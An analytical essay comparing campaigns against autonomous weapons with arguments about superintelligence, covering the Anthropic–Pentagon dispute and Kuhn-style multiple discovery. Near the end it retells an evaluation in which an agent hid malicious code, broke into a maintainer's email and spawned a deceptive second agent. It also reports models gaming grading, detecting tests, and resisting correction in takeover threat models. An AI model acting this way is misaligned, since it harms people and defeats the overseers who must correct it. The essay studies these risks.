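The two groups began to work together openly in 2015. That July the Future of Life Institute, founded the year before to reduce the risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell, who had spoken to the diplomats in Geneva in April, helped organise it. City News Service reports 34,000 signatories, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

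The letter does not mention superintelligence. It predicts that autonomous weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and armies could mass-produce them cheaply. They would then reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The letter also compares AI researchers with the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. Altmann could have agreed with nearly all of it. The letter's phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, one of the campaign's founding organisations, so by now the institute was plainly borrowing from the campaigners.

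But Russell's reasons differed from Sharkey's. He was afraid that autonomous weapons would work. He wrote in *Nature* in May 2015 that physical limits on range, speed and payload would constrain these weapons more than any weakness in their AI. If nobody has to steer each drone, a few people can release a very large number of them, which turns a small, cheap device into a weapon of mass destruction.

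His 2017 film *Slaughterbots* makes this point by showing drones that pick out their victims without difficulty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed it to diplomats in Geneva that November. This was a strange choice for Sharkey's allies, since he had argued in the same city three years earlier that robots could not comply with the law. Both claims can be true, because a terrorist does not need a drone that can spare civilians. But a diplomat who heard both might fairly have asked whether the weapons should be banned for being incapable or for being too effective.

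Not all of ICRAC's members kept their distance from the new allies. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave Asaro a grant for work on regulating autonomous artificial agents. The same programme, funded mostly by Musk, also supported research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. From then on the two groups had a funder in common.

The two groups still disagreed about what to ban. The open letter was about offensive weapons and explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones, while ICRAC's demands covered all autonomous weapons and had once covered drones too. Sharkey also continued to reject the institute's larger fear. He dismissed the 2023 statement on extinction, which Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis had all signed along with the weapons letter.

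In July 2018 the institute tried an approach that did not depend on governments, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Its signers, who included Google DeepMind and more than 2,000 individuals, promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trade or use of such weapons. Asaro and other academics had already put pressure on Google that spring with a letter, hosted by ICRAC, supporting employees who objected to the company's work on Project Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

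### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Other laboratories also loosened their rules. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy, though it still forbade using its models to develop weapons. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

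Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic out of concern about the safety of powerful AI. The company accepted most military work but refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

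In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused on the company's behalf. He argued that today's best AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. But he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

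This is very close to what Sharkey wanted in 2008 and Arkin in 2015, which was a halt until the machines are good enough. The company also worries about AI becoming too powerful, and the two positions are compatible because a model can be powerful in general and still make mistakes that nobody should accept from a weapon.

The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the dispute, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military.

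Michael also had a more practical reason, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes from the later court opinion. He feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. The company could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

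Both sides could claim to be defending human control. Anthropic wanted a person to take part in decisions to kill, while the Pentagon wanted its own people in command. The Pentagon has a point, since an officer who relies on a model needs to know that nobody outside the chain of command will change it, but that does not address Amodei's doubt about whether the model is good enough.

"Any lawful use" would not have resolved it either, because American policy permits autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says that the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise by deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. It adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model into such a weapon.

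On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California set aside one of these designations in August. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

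An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering any risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own limits. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. The judges decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a company over such limits and left open whether the limits were wise.

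Both groups sided with Anthropic within days. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's decision as a sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), the institute's chair praises Anthropic and OpenAI for defending "meaningful human control" and asks lawmakers to put the limits into law so that people's safety does not depend on a company's policy.

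The campaign may have influenced Anthropic's terms. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), the company reportedly wanted to exclude weapons that lack "context-appropriate human judgment and control", almost the exact wording of the UN draft. But Amodei's refusal was about today's AI. If a later model proved reliable and had proper oversight, he might let it choose whom to kill, which Asaro and Gubrud would still oppose.

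## Parallel arrival or different concern: the criteria and the arguments

A parallel arrival requires two groups to reach the same concern independently. Groups with no contact can still end up worried about different things, so the comparison needs a criterion for when two worries count as one. If Sharkey's colleagues and Yudkowsky's reached one conclusion from different starting points, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is right, as when two witnesses who have never met describe the same car. If they reached separate conclusions, neither group's reasons support the other's.

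Historians of science have the same difficulty whenever several people seem to make one discovery at about the same time, and they have argued about it for much longer.

### Twelve men and the conservation of energy

The sociologist Robert Merton used the word "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he cites a 1922 list of some 150 of them. He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people turn their attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder hypothesis of 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and only those made once need a special explanation. Merton also thought that multiples help confirm a discovery, though he admitted that people have sometimes reached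 the same error independently.

On this theory, a parallel arrival would be unsurprising, since everyone in the 2000s could see computers getting faster and could read Moravec and Kurzweil. But common influences explain only why people thought about dangerous machines in the same decade. Sharkey focused on the American armed forces' plans and Yudkowsky on a machine that improves itself, so they may well have seen different dangers.

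Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, raise a question that a list of multiples can easily hide, which is whether the discoverers all found the same thing. Their example is the law that energy can change form, from motion into heat for instance, while the total stays the same. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve men who had contributed to it, mostly between 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes how Kuhn sorted them:

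- Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz stated a general principle and applied it with numbers.
- Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn held that heat and work convert into each other at a fixed rate, and calculated the rate, but did not extend the idea to other forms of energy.
- Carl Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig described a single "force" that takes many forms and never disappears, but gave no numbers for it.

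Some of these men contradicted the law they are supposed to have found. In his 1824 book, Carnot wrote that heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, and that the engine uses up none of it, just as a mill uses up no water. He later changed his mind, in notes that became public only in 1878. There he put the work obtainable from a kilocalorie of heat at 370 kilogram-metres, while the modern figure is about 427.

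According to Kragh's *Conservation and controversy* (2009), Colding believed that thinking uses up the forces of nature, so their total was falling as intellectual life grew. Kragh writes that we can see only in hindsight that even Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing. He also reports the historian Kenneth Caneva's finding that Colding and his teacher, Hans Christian Ørsted, used the same words about forces but meant different things by them. Two warnings about "loss of control" could likewise express different concerns.

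Kuhn described a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon assembled the law, and did not think that all twelve had found the whole of it. The list is still in dispute. *Kuhn Revisited*, a talk given in Edinburgh in July 2026, expands it to twenty people and calls Kuhn's paper "as flawed as it was insightful".

Priority disputes are another clue, because people who believe they have made the same discovery often quarrel about who was first. In 1856 Colding claimed that his work was better founded than Mayer's, which had appeared a year before his but without experiments. Sharkey thought the warning about superintelligence was wrong and never wanted a share of the credit for it. This is only weak evidence that the two worries were separate, though, since scientists make their reputations by being first and campaigners have much less to gain from it.

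Another criterion is what contemporaries thought. Kipnis examined about 200 papers and books to see whom physicists of the time considered important. Of the 25 articles he counted from 1845 to 1850, 14 mentioned Joule and none mentioned Colding. By this criterion, the two worries about machines look separate, because the AI association's panel assigned them to different subgroups in 2009. But contemporaries can miss a connection, and most physicists in 1850 had never heard of Colding.

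### Three tests for a worry

These disputes, and a similar one in economics, suggest three tests for whether two worries are the same.

One way to judge whether two groups arrived at the same concern or at different ones is to compare their central messages. The economist Don Patinkin did this for John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* and concluded that neither Michał Kalecki nor the Stockholm School had anticipated it. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* criticises him for neglecting the sociology of knowledge. The test suits a book with one thesis better than a campaign, whose members may each have a different message.

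Another criterion is substitution. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. Two papers that displace the same predecessor do the same job, even if they use different words. The equivalent test for worries is whether one group would still be worried if the other got everything it asked for.

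Kuhn's study suggests looking for which parts of a larger worry each group held, because two groups may each hold some parts without either holding all of them.

Any of these tests can be made to give either answer by describing the concern more broadly or more narrowly. Everyone in this history, like many novelists, worried that machines may do terrible things, but no two members of ICRAC had the same worry if every detail counts. A sensible description includes only the differences that would change what somebody ought to do.

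### The fear of superintelligence, then and now

An early version appeared in *March of the Machines* (1997) by Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading and Bishop's former boss. According to Bishop's summary in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Warwick argued that robots already had the brain power of an insect, would soon have that of a cat, and would then become as intelligent as humans and subjugate us. The summary gives no reason why an intelligent machine would want to subjugate anybody.

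By 2008 Yudkowsky and Omohundro had a better argument, one that did not depend on the machine being ambitious or malicious. Machines may become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly if they help to design their own successors. Such a machine would tend to resist correction, as Omohundro argued in Memphis, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off or changes the goal. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goal its makers intend, so its goal will probably be at least slightly wrong, and by the time people notice, they may be unable to correct it. The first step was the weakest in 2008, because no machine came close to human ability across most kinds of work.

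Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, still make essentially this argument in *The Problem*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. They hold that AI is not limited to human-level ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be wrong. They expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but think an aggressive enough policy could still prevent it.

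Paul Christiano gave a more cautious version in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and neither an ordinary citizen nor Donald Trump could stop them any more than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

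His two figures for the coming year can both be right because they are for different events. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives the lower figure, which is for an actual takeover. Both are one expert's estimates, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

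The argument now also has evidence that it lacked in 2008. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's and Hinton's view that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's further claim that models can tell when somebody is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator. This evidence makes it harder to dismiss the wrong-goal problem as a philosopher's invention, though it doesn't prove that a takeover is coming.

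### Near-term and long-term worries

People often sort worries about AI by when they expect the harm to occur. Arkin did so in 2015 when he preferred "the here and now", and Sharkey did so in 2023 when he complained that talk of extinction distracted people from biased software. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and urged them to reconcile. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they are.

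The two groups are hard to separate by how far off their concerns are. ICRAC was founded to deal with weapons that mostly did not exist yet, and the signatories of its 2010 Berlin Statement argued that "long-term risks" outweighed any short-term benefits. Meanwhile, an AI takeover has come to seem nearer. The three years in Christiano's estimate end in November 2029, and the experts in Geneva have until 2028 just to recommend whether their instrument should be binding. Someone who accepts his estimate could reasonably expect a takeover before a treaty on autonomous weapons comes into force.

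Sharkey's complaint about distraction may still be fair, since newspapers and ministers can deal with only so many issues at once. But two worries can compete for attention whether they are the same or different, so the complaint does not show whether these two are the same.

### The two worries side by side

| | Critics of autonomous weapons | Writers on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A machine kills people it should not, or makes a decision that belongs to a person | A machine pursues a goal nobody intended and prevents people from changing it |
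| How capable the machine is | Usually far less capable than a person, and for Asaro it may be as simple as a mine | Far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work |
| Who is to blame | States and commanders, or, for Sparrow, perhaps nobody | The developers who build it and the governments that let them |
| What is lost | Civilian lives, accountability, dignity, peace between states | Humanity's power to decide its own future, and possibly everyone's life |
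| Scale | From one attack to a major war | The whole world, probably for good |
| What evidence counts | Military plans, the known failures of robots, accidents such as the *Vincennes* | Arguments about goals and, more recently, the behaviour of AI models in tests |
| Remedy | A treaty that bans or limits the weapons | Slowing or stopping development, or learning to build machines with the right goals |

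The campaigners were less united than the left-hand column suggests. Altmann cared most about peace between states, which Sharkey's argument from civilians and ice creams barely addresses. The right-hand column also leaves out a disagreement. Yudkowsky first hoped to build a friendly superintelligence, while Christiano now wants developers to pause training bigger models.

### The argument for parallel arrival

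Both this argument and the opposing one below are reconstructions from what members of the two groups wrote on other questions.

1. The campaigners feared that people would hand decisions to machines and then be unable to correct them.
2. Writers on superintelligence feared this too.
3. The inability to correct the machine is what makes it so dangerous. Its intelligence, its speed or the enemy's jamming only explains why people cannot correct it.
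4. The two groups reached this fear independently.
5. They therefore reached the same worry by different roads.

The best evidence for the first premise is the end of the Berlin Statement, where the signatories hoped that their principle would help to prevent "the nightmare, so often foretold, of the loss of human control". A reader who saw only those words might think Yudkowsky wrote them.

The rest of the sentence is narrower. It is about control over war, lethal force and security in particular, and "its surrender to an armed, autonomous technology". A superintelligence need not be armed. The word "surrender" also suggests that people give control away, whereas in the usual story about superintelligence the machine takes it. The contrast is limited, because people might well hand a superintelligence a great deal of power simply because it is useful. The signatories did not say who had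 so often foretold the nightmare, and they may have been thinking of films as much as of scientific warnings.

The sentence also comes at the end of a long note explaining the principle of human control, after the list of demands, and it describes a benefit that the principle "may" bring. The four founders' statement from the year before contains nothing similar.

Gubrud, who presented the first version of the Berlin Statement, was much clearer in his 2012 essay for ICRAC. He denied that the limited abilities of early robots were the campaign's main concern. He wanted to draw a line between the present and "an out-of-control future", at the point where a machine decides to use force by a process that nobody controls or fully understands. He expected people to grow more timid about dismantling the systems guarding them, because those systems would be protecting them from other systems. He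 also listed "human sovereignty" among his principles. Fourteen years later, Christiano said that even a takeover that killed nobody would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

The first premise, then, is true for Gubrud but mostly not for Sharkey in 2008. Sharkey feared that a robot would shoot the girl with the ice cream by mistake, and a robot that people could correct at any time would make the same mistake. An officer could then switch it off, but she would still be dead. Asaro would also object to a perfectly correctable robot, because he thinks a machine should not make the decision to kill.

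Combining the first premise with the fourth raises a further problem, because a parallel arrival requires the same people to have had a similar worry and to have reached it independently. Gubrud, the campaigner whose worry most resembles Yudkowsky's, is also the one with a known source in common with him, Vernor Vinge. Sharkey, Asaro and Altmann have a better claim to independence, but at least Sharkey and Asaro had worries much less like Yudkowsky's.

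A defender could answer that the physicist Altmann, who feared crises too fast for anyone to stop, meets both conditions. This is a good answer, but it covers only him, and the original claim was about the campaigners.

### The argument for a different concern

1. Two worries are different if people could remove the cause of one and leave the other in place.
2. A robot that reliably recognised civilians would remove the cause of Sharkey's original worry. It would do nothing about superintelligence, and the research behind it might even bring superintelligence closer.
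3. A halt in the training of more capable AI would relieve Christiano, at least for a while, but armies could go on using weapons such as the Harpy, which cannot tell whether a radar is on a school.
4. The campaigners feared that states would kill unlawfully with machines too limited for the task. The writers on superintelligence feared machines that would be very good at pursuing the wrong goal.
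5. The two groups therefore had different worries.

The first premise, the substitution test, gives a clear result for Sharkey but a less clear one for the others. Asaro and Gubrud would still object to a robot that recognised every civilian, so the second premise doesn't apply to their worries. Their worries may differ from Yudkowsky's for other reasons, but those reasons aren't part of this argument.

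The remedies are also weaker evidence of different concerns than they seem, because people choose a remedy partly according to whom they can influence. A physicist who has spent his career on treaties will propose a treaty, and a former head of alignment research at OpenAI will talk about training runs, even if both fear the same thing.

Altmann's remedy broadly resembles Christiano's. Altmann wanted to limit weapons before armies depended on them. Christiano told his audience that "our brakes are not good enough", and that developers should slow down now until they have the means to slow down later. Both expected competition to make restraint harder over time. Christiano especially fears a moment when the United States decides that further development is unsafe but an adversary already has the technology. He also wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect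 their models and research secrets from theft. ICRAC's programme has no real counterpart to this proposal.

The contrast between incompetent and competent machines is the most memorable part of the argument, but it is a little less sharp than it sounds. Sharkey thought no programmer could write down what "civilian" means, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could yet write down what people value. Both were describing a machine that carries out its instructions and does something its makers never wanted. Hinton put the later version simply in Toronto, when he said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

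But Sharkey's robot does not resist when an engineer corrects its definition of a civilian. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop the correction, and might be able to. Trial and error is therefore a reasonable way to improve the robot, although the errors would be terrible for civilians, but it could be fatal with a superintelligence.

### Partial overlap

A third possibility, suggested by Kuhn's twelve men, is that the two groups held different but overlapping parts of a larger worry about giving machines power over people.

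The campaigners against autonomous weapons and the writers on superintelligence do seem to share at least three concerns. Some people in both groups thought that makers could not fully specify what they wanted from a machine, some thought that competition would push people to delegate more than they wished, and some feared that people would lose the ability to stop what they had started. Arguments based on the law of war, and the idea that death by machine offends human dignity, come almost entirely from the campaigners. Concerns about self-improvement and deception come largely from the writers on superintelligence.

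The answer that the concerns partly overlap risks being trivially true. Someone who fears drunken surgeons and someone who fears dishonest bankers both worry about misplaced trust, but pointing out that overlap teaches us little. A claim of partial overlap is worth making only if it specifies which parts people share and implies something that could have been false but turns out to be true.

This implies that people who accept the parts of the argument that both groups share should find it easier to support the other group's measures. The record fits this fairly well. Gubrud, who feared losing the ability to stop, took superintelligence seriously. Sharkey, whose case rested on the limits of machines, dismissed the 2023 statement on extinction. Russell, from the other group, feared superintelligence and also campaigned against autonomous weapons. But these are only three people, chosen after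 the fact, and people often become allies for reasons unrelated to theory.

The analogy with Kuhn also has a limit. Physicists could put the pieces of energy conservation together because the pieces described one quantity, which they could measure. Joule showed in 1845, for example, that a falling weight warms water by a definite amount. No comparable measurement shows that a machine misreading a toy gun and a machine deceiving its makers are two forms of the same problem.

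### Five cases

The disagreement is easier to see when the arguments are applied to particular machines. The table shows whether each argument gives a reason to object to each machine, regardless of whether the person who made the argument would dislike it.

| Case | Sharkey's argument from limits | Asaro's from human judgement | Gubrud's from human control | The superintelligence argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
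| A sentry that shoots children with toy guns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| A robot that obeys the law of war perfectly | No | Yes | Yes | Only if its obedience might be a pretence |
| Two systems that escalate a crisis | In part | Yes | Yes | In part |
| An obedient robot army that serves a tyrant | No | Yes, if the robots choose whom to kill | Yes | No |
| A superhuman system that deceives its operators and has no weapons | No | No | Only if it comes to rule people by force | Yes |

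The sentry is the best example for the view that the two worries are separate. All the campaigners would want it removed, and Sharkey's reason is enough to justify removing it. Someone who fears superintelligence could point out that the sentry has a badly specified goal, such as "shoot anyone holding a gun", but the people who installed it can see what happened and take it away, and a more intelligent sentry would probably not have fired.

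The campaigners disagree about the law-abiding robot. It passes the test that Sharkey proposed in 2009, and Arkin would welcome it, but Asaro and Gubrud would reject it. A reader of Christiano might reject it too, because a system that can recognise a test can behave perfectly until the test is over. Asaro would object even if everyone knew for certain that the robot would behave the same way after the test. Only Gubrud's objection and the one drawn from Christiano overlap, because part of what troubled Gubrud was a decision made by a process that nobody fully understands.

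The strongest support for parallel arrival comes from the scenario in which two rival autonomous weapons systems escalate a conflict into a war that neither government wants or can stop in time, and the result may be catastrophic. Gubrud wrote that violence might start from "unanticipated interactions" between such systems, and Bishop thought that a clash of this kind could threaten humanity even if no machine became more intelligent than people. Sharkey's argument applies to this scenario only if one of the systems misinterprets its sensor data.

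Yet the usual remedy for superintelligence, giving the system the right goals, would not work in this case. Even if each system had exactly the goal its own government gave it, both might still escalate, because each would be responding sensibly to the other. Better goals would help only if the governments included a willingness to back down, and Gubrud expected them to leave that out. The case resembles superintelligence in the loss of control, but the cause is speed and rivalry, which can be explained without a theory of minds.

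The tyrant's army raises the question of whose control people are afraid of losing. The tyrant himself loses none, since his robots make no mistakes by his standards, and any progress in making machines obey makes him stronger. His army therefore falls outside the standard argument about superintelligence and outside Christiano's definition of a takeover, because a human is still in control. But his subjects might not notice much difference from a takeover, since they would be as powerless against the robots as Christiano imagines everyone being against AI.

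People on both sides nevertheless feared this army, including both Human Rights Watch and Hibbard, who expected superintelligence. Gubrud warned that people might become "tyrants who rule through robot soldiers", or peasants under a robotic regime, or both. The Berlin Statement does not fit this case well. It requires at least one human being to be responsible and legally accountable for each decision to use force, and a tyrant would willingly take that role in a country where no court dared to try him.

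The unarmed deceiver is the clearest case on the other side. ICRAC's founders proposed limits on weapons, which this system does not have. But Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. It could recruit human allies, or confuse the public about whether the trouble came from AI, the government or technology companies.

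Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. As Field retells it, a human who maintained the software stood in the way. The agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The incident shows that a model can deceive people in pursuit of a task, though not that it could do so undetected for long, since the agent was far from superhuman and people found out what it had done.

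Gubrud's principle would still give some protection against such a system. If every weapon needs a human decision before it fires, a machine would need a person's decision to use force. But the person with the authority to fire would depend on information that the machine could falsify, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* depended on an unintentionally misleading symbol on a screen.
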